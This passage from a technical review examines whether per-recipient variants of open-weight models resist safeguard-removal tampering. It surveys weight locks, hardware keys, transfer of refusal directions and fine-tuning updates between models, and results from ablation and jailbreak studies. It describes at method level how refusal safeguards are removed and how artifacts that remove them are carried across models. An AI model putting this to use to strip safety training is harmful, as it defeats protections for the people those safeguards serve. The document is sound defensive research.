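Even if the mask stays hidden, it is poorly suited to locking each copy separately. The developer creates the mask during the original training, so giving each recipient a different one would mean retraining the whole model for each recipient. If all the copies share one mask, a single leak exposes them all. Any recipient allowed to fine-tune the model also needs the mask, which works equally well for harmful fine-tuning.

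Other designs make the key necessary for running the model at all. Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, inserts a step just before a language model's output matrix. With the right key, the step restores the activations to the form the output matrix requires; otherwise, it scrambles them. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 31 with the key and 1.25 million without it. These tests used only 20 examples each, and the extra step cut the model's speed by about 40 percent.

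Khan assumes that a trusted service holds the keys and that the user can't remove the added step. Neither assumption is true when an open-weight model runs on the recipient's own machine. The recipient controls the software and has the key, so they can keep the correct transformation in place while training the model.

### Keys inside a chip

The remaining option is to keep the key in hardware. In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a lock in which the weights are public but an AI chip holds the key. They shuffled some of the values inside one block of the model. The chip restores the order as it computes, but on other hardware the wrong values reach the next matrix. They chose values that produce unusually large activations, because language models depend heavily on those activations. They also mixed the values with a rotation so that an attacker couldn't recover most of the model's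 quality by guessing a few important positions.

A lock with a 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1 percent to the computation. On four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, random wrong keys made the output useless in every configuration. The researchers then tried to reconstruct the key by comparing the locked model's outputs with those of a working copy. In two-hour attacks, they placed at most 86 percent of the values correctly when the lock covered 256 values, and at most 38 percent when it covered 8,192. They concede that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the locked block.

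*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues) describes ways to tie a model to an individual machine. In its "hard" locks, the developer encrypts the weights with a key derived from a physical property of the authorized device. The number of clock cycles a graphics processor takes for certain operations is one such property, but it gives fewer than 20 bits for the key. An attacker could try all 2^20 possibilities in 16 days, at about 1.3 seconds per guess for a small image classifier. The state of a memory chip at startup gives more than 256 bits, far too many to guess, but using it requires firmware support that is currently missing.

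For their "soft" locks, which need no encryption, the researchers train a model to work well only in the form that the authorized hardware runs efficiently, for example with half its weights removed. One image classifier was 94 percent accurate in the authorized form but only about 10 percent accurate, no better than chance, in another. Retraining a locked model took about as much computing as training it originally and didn't always restore its accuracy. But an attacker could instead imitate the authorized form on other hardware, though this roughly halved the speed of a language model.

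Of the methods in this section, locking a copy to one machine comes closest to a working per-recipient variant. Someone who steals the file can't use it without the right device. Clifford and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights but no authorized hardware. Li and colleagues assume the attacker can query an authorized chip but can't read its key or run an unauthorized model on it. A recipient who wants to tamper with their own copy already has an authorized device, so the protection depends on what that device lets them do.

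Suppose the developer encrypts the weights θ with a different key *s*ᵢ for each recipient *i* and sends them *E*(θ, *s*ᵢ). To run the model in ordinary software, the recipient has to undo the encryption:

*E*⁻¹(*E*(θ, *s*ᵢ), *s*ᵢ) = θ.

The recipient has the working weights in memory and can train them like those of any other model. Unlocking them takes little time, so *r* barely changes. Each recipient also ends up with the same θ, even if the encrypted files differed. An artifact made on one unlocked copy therefore works on all the others, and the attackers' total falls back to about *D*, as if the developer had sent everybody the same file. If the lock instead keeps the weights shuffled and the software corrects for this as it runs, a recipient who knows the key can build the correction into the next matrix and get an ordinary model.

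The hardware therefore has to keep both the key and the unlocked weights from the recipient. It also has to reject modified models. Li and colleagues lock only one block and publish the weights of the others, so if the chip accepted any file with the right shuffle, a recipient could alter the unlocked blocks and run the result. As one direction for future work, Rosati and colleagues suggest hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running. With all of these protections, the recipient can use the model but can't inspect or change it. This is much like using a model on the developer's server, except that the machine is in the recipient's building.

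Separate keys would still be useful in such a system, because a key extracted from one chip wouldn't open any other recipient's file. But that key would still unlock a complete set of working weights, and attackers who share models need only one set.

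## Which products of tampering carry over from one model to another?

Rearranging or locking each copy does little to stop a person who runs a tampering recipe. But many people instead download an artifact that somebody else has made, such as a weight difference or a refusal direction, and apply it in seconds. If the artifact works only on the copy it came from, they can't use it on theirs.

Some products of tampering work only on the copy they were made for, as the earlier results on rotated refusal directions and soft prompts showed. Others carry over between models that differ far more than per-recipient variants would, especially if someone lines the models up first.

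### Adding one model's update to another

The simplest way to reuse fine-tuning is to subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and add the difference to another model. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the difference between the base and instruction-trained versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1 of the same size, with no further training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

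| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the update from 3.0 | Meta's instruction-trained 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| School mathematics | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

The borrowed update turned a model that mostly ignored instructions into one that followed them about as well as Meta's own version. The updates in the study were useful ones, and none removed a safeguard. But adding an update works the same way whatever behavior it changes, so one that removes refusals would probably also carry over between such similar models.

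To find out when the method fails, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints (saved stages) from the original training of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on the same mathematics problems, then applied each checkpoint's update to the others. The last checkpoint scored 65.5 percent on school mathematics before fine-tuning and 75.5 percent after it. It scored 77.1 percent with the update from the checkpoint just before it, but only 17.3 percent with an update from much earlier in training, far below its score with no update.

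The researchers attribute this to linear mode connectivity, which two models have if every model on the straight line between their weights also performs well. Updates worked best between checkpoints that were close in this sense. Variants made by lightly fine-tuning one model would probably be close too, so they would offer little protection against updates taken from another variant.

Even a harmful mismatch was easy to repair. When the researchers added the bad update to the last checkpoint and then trained it further, it reached 78.7 percent, better than fine-tuning without the update. In general, models with a borrowed update learned faster than those without. An artifact that fails on a new copy may therefore still give an attacker a head start, which would lower *r*, the work of running the recipe on that copy.

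### Lining up the models first

A rotated copy would defeat simple addition. Suppose a matrix that reads the running list of activations is *W* in copy A and *WQ* in copy B, and an attacker adds copy A's update Δ to copy B. The result is

*WQ* + Δ = (*W* + Δ*Q*⁻¹)*Q*.

Copy B now behaves as copy A would with the update Δ*Q*⁻¹, which responds to the wrong combinations of activations. Copy B needs the update Δ*Q* instead. An attacker who has both copies can estimate *Q* and make the correction.

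*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) presents TransFusion, which uses only the weights to transfer an update between models that differ in the order of their units. It first pairs the attention heads of two transformers by comparing their singular values, which don't depend on the order of the units inside a head. Then it matches the units within each pair of heads and reorders the update accordingly.

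The test used two image models with the same design but different training data. Adding the update directly lowered accuracy on all four tasks, by as much as 22 percentage points. After reordering, accuracy rose on all four, but by no more than 5 points. On satellite images, for example, the second model went from 49 to 54 percent, while fine-tuning had brought the first model above 95 percent. Independently trained models evidently differ in much more than the order of their units.

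*Theseus*, a later method from the same laboratory, compares activations instead of weights. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, ran both models on the same inputs and, for each layer, looked for the rotation *T* that minimizes

‖*H*_A*T* − *H*_B‖²,

where each row of *H*_A and *H*_B contains the two models' activations for the same piece of input. This is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and a standard matrix calculation solves it. If the models have lists of different lengths, *T* fits the shorter list into the longer one. With one such map for a layer's inputs and another for its outputs, the carried-over update is

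Δ_B = *T*_outᵀ Δ_A *T*_in.

The table shows average accuracy on eight image tasks, in percent.

| How the models differed | Target model | With the carried-over update | Target fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 60.3 | 75.5 | 92.3 |
| Target has longer activation lists | 58.8 | 69.5 | 90.4 |
| Target also has twice as many layers | 73.6 | 80.2 | 94.6 |

The carried-over updates achieved about a third to a half of the gain from fine-tuning. In the second row's test, padding the original update with zeros to make it fit lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, so the gain comes from the alignment. The researchers chose the strength of each update using labeled examples of the task, which somewhat inflates the results.

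Updates carry over much more easily between variants that differ only in layout. Theseus has to approximate the rotation between independently trained models because no exact one exists. Two rotated copies of the same model are related by an exact rotation, which the same calculation would recover almost perfectly given enough varied text. The carried-over update would then affect copy B as it did copy A.

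### Carrying a direction across

Refusal directions and other steering vectors (directions that change a model's behavior when somebody adds them to its activations) need only one map, from the activations of one model to those of the other:

*a*_B ≈ *Ma*_A + *b*.

A direction is a difference between two activations, so *b* cancels out and the direction *d* simply becomes *Md*.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map that carries steering vectors from one model to another, without running the models on any text. They fitted it to the models' output matrices, which have one row for each token. Models in the same family share a vocabulary, so their rows can be matched token by token. Vectors mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion-parameter model in most tests, and their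 effects followed roughly the same curve as those of the larger model's own vectors. Refusal was one of the seven behaviors tested, but the paper's example question for it is whether there is a God, so the result is little evidence about refusal of dangerous requests.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested dangerous behavior more directly. They studied models that can call tools, for instance to filter job applications. They estimated a direction associated with harmful calls in a small model, then used a map fitted only on harmless inputs to transfer it to a larger model of the same family. The table shows how many percentage points the transferred direction added to the rate of harmful calls, and how many a direction estimated in the larger model itself added.

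| Models | Carried-over direction | Larger model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 to 27 billion parameters | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral 3, 8 to 14 billion | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | +27.5 | +76.8 |

Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points. As a stricter control, the researchers computed a direction after shuffling the labels for which responses were harmful. On the largest Llama model, that direction raised the rate by 46.5 points, more than the carried-over direction did, so some of the effect there may have little to do with harm. The AI judges also often disagreed when scoring this model's responses.

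The Qwen result is odd because the borrowed direction worked far better than the model's own. The Qwen models rarely made harmful calls, so there may have been too few examples to estimate a good direction. The researchers also chose each direction's strength separately, so the two columns don't compare the directions at equal strength.

Refusal directions can even transfer between different architectures. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, transferred them between transformers and state-space models, which use a running memory instead of attention to carry information through the text. The table shows the percentage of dangerous requests that led to an unsafe answer.

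| Models | No edit | Carried-over direction removed | Own direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama 3.1 | 2.5 | 79.0 | 50.5 | 8.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral | 26.5 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0 | 25.5 | 42.0 | 0.0 |

These maps could stretch the space as well as rotate it. Limiting the map to a rotation worked at least as well from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, with a rate of 44 percent. Results on two other architectures were weaker or mixed. On RWKV-6, a recurrent model, removing the carried-over direction raised the rate from 3 to 55 percent, but removing a random one raised it to 32 percent, so part of the effect was probably general damage to the model. On Zamba2, a hybrid, the rate reached 93 percent when the researchers edited the state-space layers and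 17 percent when they edited the attention layers. They fitted their maps on both harmful and harmless prompts, which makes this a weaker test than the one in *PRISM*, but an attacker who has harmful prompts could do the same.

A fourth study avoids comparing activations prompt by prompt. Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, describes the refusal direction of one model as a mixture of 20 concept directions, such as "math", "legal language" and "deception". If the columns of *C*_A are the concept directions in model A, the mixture is a list of coefficients *w* with

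*r*_A ≈ *C*_A*w*.

Mixing model B's own concept directions in the same proportions then gives *r*_B ≈ *C*_B*w*. Across eight pairs of models, this cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 92–99 percent to 0–14 percent. In one pair, the method lowered the rate by 81 percentage points, while a random direction lowered it by 2. The study doesn't show that harmless prompts are enough, because the prompts used on the second model, which Cristofano describes as benign, include requests for malware and examples of refusals.

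The coefficients would also survive a rotation. In a rotated copy, the concept directions become *Q*⁻¹*C*_A, and

(*Q*⁻¹*C*_A)*w* = *Q*⁻¹(*C*_A*w*) ≈ *Q*⁻¹*r*_A,

which is the direction that copy needs. An attacker could publish 20 numbers per layer that work on every layout, along with the prompts for computing the concepts. The person who downloads them has to run those prompts on their own copy, though, and at that point they are running a recipe.

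The same objection applies to most of these methods. Fitting a map between two models requires activations or weights from both, while computing a new refusal direction requires only some prompts and the copy at hand. Carrying over a direction makes sense mainly when examples are scarce. Bosco and Srinivasan found that, with the same few labeled prompts from the second model, a carried-over direction detected 74 percent of harmful prompts in an unfamiliar category and a new one detected 63 percent, at equal rates of false alarms. An attacker who can look up hundreds of harmful prompts doesn't have that shortage of examples.

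### Weights that refuse to merge

*MergeBarrier* is the best evidence that a developer can deliberately block one kind of artifact. *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to stop people from merging a specialized model with others. Merging combines the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base, for example by averaging them or adding up their updates. Merging depends on the same linear connectivity as borrowed updates do.

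The defense changes the weights while keeping the model's function nearly the same. In the attention layers, it rotates the queries and keys together, choosing a rotation that moves the weights far from those of related models. This ruins a merge with those models.

| | Query weight | Key weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to protect | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Related model | 3.2 | 2.1 | 6.72 |
| Average of the two | 3.1 | 2.05 | 6.36 |
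| Protected model, signs flipped | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| Average of protected and related model | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Flipping both signs leaves the product at 6, but averaging afterward nearly erases it. The real method flips only some directions, because a complete flip would be too easy to spot and reverse. It also replaces the activation function in the feed-forward layers with a polynomial approximation and publishes the polynomial's coefficients instead of the original weights.

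Li and colleagues protected three models based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Protection lowered the mathematics model's score on school problems from 58.8 to 57.9 percent. Merging the unprotected model with a general-purpose one by adding up their updates produced a model that scored 62.2 percent on the same problems, while the same merge with the protected model scored zero. Across all tests, merges with unprotected models scored about eight times as high as merges with protected ones. Training the merged model further on limited data helped only slightly.

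PaRaMS, an earlier defense that relied on reordering and rescaling, did almost nothing in the same tests because the attackers could undo the changes by comparing the protected model with the public base model. MergeBarrier's rotation may have a similar weakness. Fine-tuning moves weights only a little, so an attacker could try to estimate the rotation by fitting the protected query and key matrices to those of the base model. The attacks in the paper instead put the base model's weights back into the altered layers, which throws away what the specialized model had learned there.

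The polynomial is probably harder to undo. The researchers argue that recovering the original weights from it "reduces to" Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers consider very hard. As stated, this reduction is in the wrong direction. It means that somebody who could solve Learning With Errors could recover the weights, but a proof of security would have to show that recovering the weights is at least as hard as solving Learning With Errors.

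The defense's main limitation against tampering is that a recipient doesn't need the original weights. They can run the protected model and calculate gradients through a polynomial as easily as through any other smooth function. The paper tests fine-tuning after a merge but not fine-tuning of the protected model itself. The defense also wouldn't stop someone from using a refusal direction taken from a closely related model. It changes numbers inside the blocks but leaves the residual stream between them nearly the same, so the direction should fit as well as before. A developer who wanted to block borrowed directions would also have to rotate the residual stream.

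### Training data that fit only one model

The text used for harmful fine-tuning normally works on any model, but training data can be specific to a model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Another model that was trained on the numbers also became fond of owls, but generally only if the two had started from the same weights.

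The numbers contain faint statistical traces of how the trait changed the first model's weights, although a person reading them would find nothing about owls. When a second model with the same starting weights learns to imitate the numbers, its weights shift in a similar direction and it acquires the trait. In a model with unrelated weights, imitating the same numbers causes a different shift.

Ordinary harmful training examples state the wanted behavior in plain language, so any model that can read them can learn from them, whatever its starting weights. This is why Qi and colleagues could use the same ten examples on two companies' models. A developer would struggle to make harmful training data copy-specific, because the attacker chooses the data and has no reason to choose examples that work on only one copy.

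Rotated copies that train on the same text with plain gradient descent keep behaving identically, so even the number lists would pass the fondness for owls to every copy. To prevent that, the developer would need copies with different training histories.

### Who would have to start again

Different layouts would stop someone who downloads a weight difference or direction and applies it unchanged. They would have to run the recipe themselves, which raises their cost in the earlier arithmetic from nearly nothing to *r*. That could matter for people who can download a file but can't operate research software.

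In all the studies above, the researchers had both models, whereas a recipient of one variant might never see another. But someone who publishes a direction could include part of their copy's embedding table. Other recipients could then find the rotation between the two copies by comparing it with the same part of their own table. More simply, the publisher could share the whole tampered model, as many people already do. For a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight, that is about 14 gigabytes, compared with about 8 kilobytes for a direction.

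Giving recipients different weight layouts would also break harmless artifacts, such as fine-tuning updates. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on Turkish and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1. This raised Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2 percent without retraining. If every recipient had a differently rotated copy, small groups could not share such updates without first working out how their copies differ.

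## How well does one recipe work on models trained differently?

A recipient who can't use somebody else's artifact has to run the recipe on their own copy. The work this takes (*r* in the earlier arithmetic) depends on whether the recipe works on a copy its inventor never saw. Existing open-weight models provide a natural experiment because they differ in training data, architecture and safety training, probably by much more than one developer's variants for separate recipients would. A recipe that works on all these models with little adjustment should also work on most variants of a single model.

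### Nine attacks on 21 models

Hossain and colleagues used their TamperBench toolkit to run nine tampering attacks on 21 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Six of the attacks are forms of harmful fine-tuning. Two train on harmless data to test whether safeguards erode by accident, and one alters the model's activations while it runs. For every pair of attack and model, a program searched for the most damaging settings, so the search is part of the recipe and nobody had to study the individual model.

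An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers counted only attacks that left a model with at least 90 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search can select a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge left. The version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harm score, for example, had dropped from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro.

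Every model had at least one attack that raised its harm score above 0.74 while meeting the condition. Scores were similar across the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defense, even though these came from three companies. The most harmful attack on each model scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and the average over all the malicious attacks was between 0.82 and 0.85.

Some smaller models had lower harm scores, mainly because they were less capable. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model refused 12 percent of harmful requests and the 8-billion-parameter one refused 10 percent, but their average harm scores were 0.76 and 0.84. The smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing. The usual safety training didn't have a consistent effect either. After tampering, safety-trained Qwen3 models scored somewhat lower than their base models, while safety-trained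 Llama 3 models scored higher than theirs, apparently because they had learned to give better answers.

The exact scores depend on the judge. A second automatic judge gave lower scores and a wider spread, with averages between 0.55 and 0.78 for the undefended Llama and Qwen3 models. Larger models showed no sign of resisting better in a smaller test, where one form of harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

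Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defenses. Only TAR, the defense that trains against simulated tampering, clearly helped. It lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, and after malicious tampering the model still refused 38 percent of harmful requests, compared with 10 percent for the undefended version. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 percent for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

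Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three models themselves, and none of the resulting 21 models withstood the full set of attacks without losing much of its ability. They also tried a deliberately weak attack, with little training and few harmful examples. Against it, a defense called Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 on both. Differences between models that greatly affect the results of a weak attack can therefore have little effect on those of a strong one.

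### Older and newer releases

Most of these attacks retrain the model, but Young compared methods that remove refusal by editing the weights without fine-tuning. Most are direction-based, and one optimizes the edit directly. That method's developer had reported that direction-based removal usually works on older models but is often not enough on the latest ones, which would suggest that safety training has become harder to undo.

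Young tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family, published 9 to 23 months apart. Every method had the same search budget and the same limit on how far an edit could shift the model's responses to harmless requests. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used.

The table shows the newer release's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages three methods, or four for the small Qwen pair.

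| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After the optimization-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen pair | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The effect in the last two columns changes sign and size from pair to pair, so newer models do not generally resist removal better than older ones. In the four pairs of larger models, no newer release kept more refusal than the older one under every method. Some of the increases have other explanations. The newer Qwen models already refused more before editing, which accounts for nearly all of their increase after direction-based removal. The Gemma increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had helped to compile. On the public prompts, the newer Gemma model kept less refusal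 than the older one.

OLMo is the clearest case of real hardening. The two releases refused about equally often before editing, but one direction-based method left the older release refusing 3.6 percent of the prompts and the newer one 65.0 percent. This pair's average increase was also the only one in the table that exceeded the variation between runs by both of Young's estimates of that variation.

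But an attacker can try more than one method. The next table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused before editing, after the least effective method, and after the most effective one.

| Model | Unedited | Least effective method | Most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 26.6 |
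| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 52.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 73.8 | 18.0 |

On Gemma-4-31B, one method failed completely and another removed almost every refusal. One direction-based method was the most effective on five of the ten models, the optimization-based edit on four, and another direction-based method on one. Someone who used only one method would therefore still face substantial refusals on some models, but trying them all would reduce refusals to 18 percent or less on nine models.

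Trying all the methods takes little time. On the larger models, using one high-end graphics processor, the median search took 18 minutes for a direction-based method and 81 minutes for the optimization-based edit. Three direction-based searches and one optimization-based search would take about two and a quarter hours, close to the 2 hours assumed for *r* in the earlier illustration. The attacker would then need more time, again mostly machine time, to test the edited models on fresh prompts, because the method that did best during the search was also the best on the held-out prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

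These figures may also understate what a determined attacker can do, because Young gave every method a fixed budget. Other people had already published edited versions of some of the same models. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 percent of the prompts, compared with 14.0 percent for Young's best version, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7 percent, compared with 10.8 percent. Both versions' average scores on ability tests stayed within a percentage point of the original models' scores. Even the OLMo release that held up well against direction-based removal had almost no safeguard left after somebody used a different method or a larger edit.

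The individual numbers are uncertain. Young ran each method only once on each of the larger models, and in the small Qwen pair, repeating the optimization-based edit with different random numbers reduced its 14.2-point increase to zero. Nobody checked the judge against human readers on the edited models, and its results differed from a simple count of refusal phrases by an average of 7 points per model. The two releases in a pair also differ in architecture and often in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training. Still, these problems can't explain a gap as large as the one on Gemma-4-31B, from 90.1 to 0.6 percent.

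### Why one method fails on some models

Refusal seems to be organized differently in different models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests this by computing refusal directions from 11 separate sources of prompts, such as requests for hate speech, requests for help with crimes, and requests for something the model can't do. The researchers removed each direction in turn and tested the model on prompts from all the sources. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused before the removal but not afterward, out of all the harmful prompts it had originally refused.

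| Direction removed | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best from a single source | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Median from a single source | 6.5 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| From a broader choice of prompts | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

On the Qwen model, three of the 11 directions removed about half or more of the refusals, including refusals of quite different kinds of request. On Gemma, eight of the 11 removed less than 2 percent. Someone who developed the recipe on Qwen with one source of prompts might think it worked well in general, then find it did almost nothing on Gemma.

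A broader choice of prompts worked on all three models. The figures in the last row are the best from several ways of choosing the prompts, and other random draws did much worse, so an attacker would need some trial and error. But the attacker can collect a broad set of prompts once and let a program try different selections on each copy. Handling the differences between models then mostly adds to *D*, the cost of developing the recipe, and only the machine time for the trials adds to *r*.

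Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests a possible source of these differences. Refusals in safety training often begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Each of these examples pushes the model's activations in a similar direction, so refusal becomes concentrated in that direction, and removing it disables most refusal. If the refusals begin in many different ways, the examples push the activations in more varied directions.

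Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which adds up the squares of a matrix's singular values and divides by the largest square. It indicates roughly how many directions the matrix makes substantial use of. For the matrix that records the first token of every refusal in the training data, Labunets proves that

stable rank = 1 / *f*,

where *f* is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. If 80 percent begin the same way, the stable rank is 1.25. If ten openings are equally common, it is 10.

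The proof covers only the training data, so experiments are needed to show whether the spread reaches the model's activations. In experiments on a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, when openings were more varied, the activations had higher stable ranks and removal with a single direction was less effective. Young mentions this as a possible reason the newer OLMo release is resistant, but did not measure the stable rank in that release.

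Developers could use varied refusals to make a model harder to tamper with by one method, but that alone would not make copies differ, since every copy could have the same refusals. The optimization-based edit still removed most refusals from the newer OLMo model.

### Sibling models

The models compared so far come from different families or generations. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied models much closer to per-recipient variants. For each of 25 mixtures of training data, they used three 1-billion-parameter models whose original training had started from different random numbers. They then gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

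The researchers tested each model on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around the safeguard. For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the prompts' success rates on one model and on the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts worked equally well on both, after correcting for chance.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
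|---|---|
| Original training run, but not the order of safety training | 0.984 |
| Training data, but not the original training run | 0.811 |
| Neither the training data nor the original training run | 0.779 |

Repeating only the last stage of training, which a developer could perhaps afford to do for each recipient, barely changes which prompts work. A separate original training run changes this more. The jailbreak method that worked best on one model was still the best in 67 percent of pairs after new safety training, but in only 27 percent after a new original run.

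Even a separate original training run gives little protection. Chang and colleagues took the 10 percent of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another model trained separately on the same data. The prompts succeeded only 7 percent less often on the second model. A developer would have to pay for a complete training run per recipient to get this much diversity, and it would barely hinder an attacker with a few hundred good prompts.

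Jailbreak prompts are finished attacks, so these results concern transfer and say little about the cost of running a recipe on another copy.

### From existing models to purpose-built variants

This evidence favors the attacker. Tampering methods carry over between companies, architectures and generations, and when they need adjusting, a program can usually adjust them in a few hours. Variants of one model would share an architecture and most of their training, so the adjustments should be smaller. Young cites a study of 24 open models in which architecture and safety training best predicted how easily direction-based removal worked. A developer who wants all the variants to run on the same software can't vary the architecture much, so safety training is the main one of the two left to vary.

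The main weakness of the inference is that nobody designed the differences between these models to defeat a recipe. Even so, the differences were enough to make one method fail outright on Gemma-4-31B. A developer could do better by producing many candidates, attacking each one and releasing only those that resist, much as Ding and colleagues did with image classifiers. But the developer can only select against existing methods. A variant selected for its resistance to direction-based removal might be as vulnerable to the optimization-based edit as the newer OLMo model was, and one new method could then work on every variant.

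A low refusal rate also doesn't mean that a model gives competent harmful help. When the larger edited models in Young's comparison did not refuse a harmful prompt, a second classifier judged only 75 percent of the responses to be harmful. Young also cites a study in which removing a direction raised unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 percent but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. A recipe's measured success may therefore overstate how dangerous the resulting model is.

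This is a reason to worry less about tampering in general, but it doesn't support giving recipients different copies. Removing refusals lets a model use abilities it already has, and the variants would all have about the same abilities because they are supposed to be equally useful. Most of Young's edits had little effect on ability, with average changes on five tests between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points.

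### What a direct test would measure

There seems to be no published experiment that tests tampering recipes on variants built for separate recipients. Researchers could run one by making, say, 30 variants of one capable open-weight model with each method under consideration. An attack team would develop its recipes, including the automatic search for settings, on ten of the variants. The team would know how the developer makes variants but not the secret choices behind any one of them. It would then have to run its recipes unchanged on the other 20.

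The main result would be the work needed on a new variant compared with the work needed on one that the team had already studied:

diversity factor = *r*(new variant) / *r*(studied variant).

For both kinds of variant, *r* would mean the work of starting from the untouched copy and reaching a set level of competent harmful help with most of the model's ability intact. These invented figures show how to read the factor:

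| Outcome | Hours on a studied variant | Hours on a new variant | Diversity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard is weak and diversity adds nothing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The safeguard is strong but diversity adds nothing | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Diversity obstructs the recipe | 2 | 40 | 20 |

In the middle row, the developer would get the same protection by giving everyone identical copies of the stronger model, as long as attackers can't reuse finished artifacts. Only the last row shows a benefit against the recipe itself.

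If the recipes fail on some of the new variants, the team should be allowed to improve the recipes using half of those variants and retest them on the other half. If one correction works on all the remaining variants, the diversity has raised only *D*, but if each variant needs its own correction, *r* has gone up.

The researchers would also have to run each recipe several times on the same variant. Young's repeated searches gave noticeably different refusal rates on the same model, so a difference between two variants might be due to chance. And they should try several kinds of recipe, because an experiment that used only the least effective method on Gemma-4-31B would have wrongly suggested that the model's safeguard couldn't be removed.

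A small version of this test would take fairly few resources. Chang and colleagues have published the weights of their safety-trained models, so other researchers could develop a recipe on some of these models and measure how much more work the others require.

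## Could each copy carry a different safeguard?

Giving each copy a different weight layout changes where the safeguard sits but not how it works, so one method still removes it from every copy. A developer could instead send out copies in which refusal works in different ways, so that attackers would need more than one method. For example, one recipient's model might have no single refusal direction worth removing, and another's might break when trained on harmful answers.

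Since 2024, researchers have published several safeguards that a developer could mix like this. They built each one to protect a single model, so their tests mainly measure how much it adds to *D*, the cost of developing an attack. Whether a mixture also raises the cost of attacking each further copy depends on how many different attacks the safeguards require.

### Refusal that survives ablation

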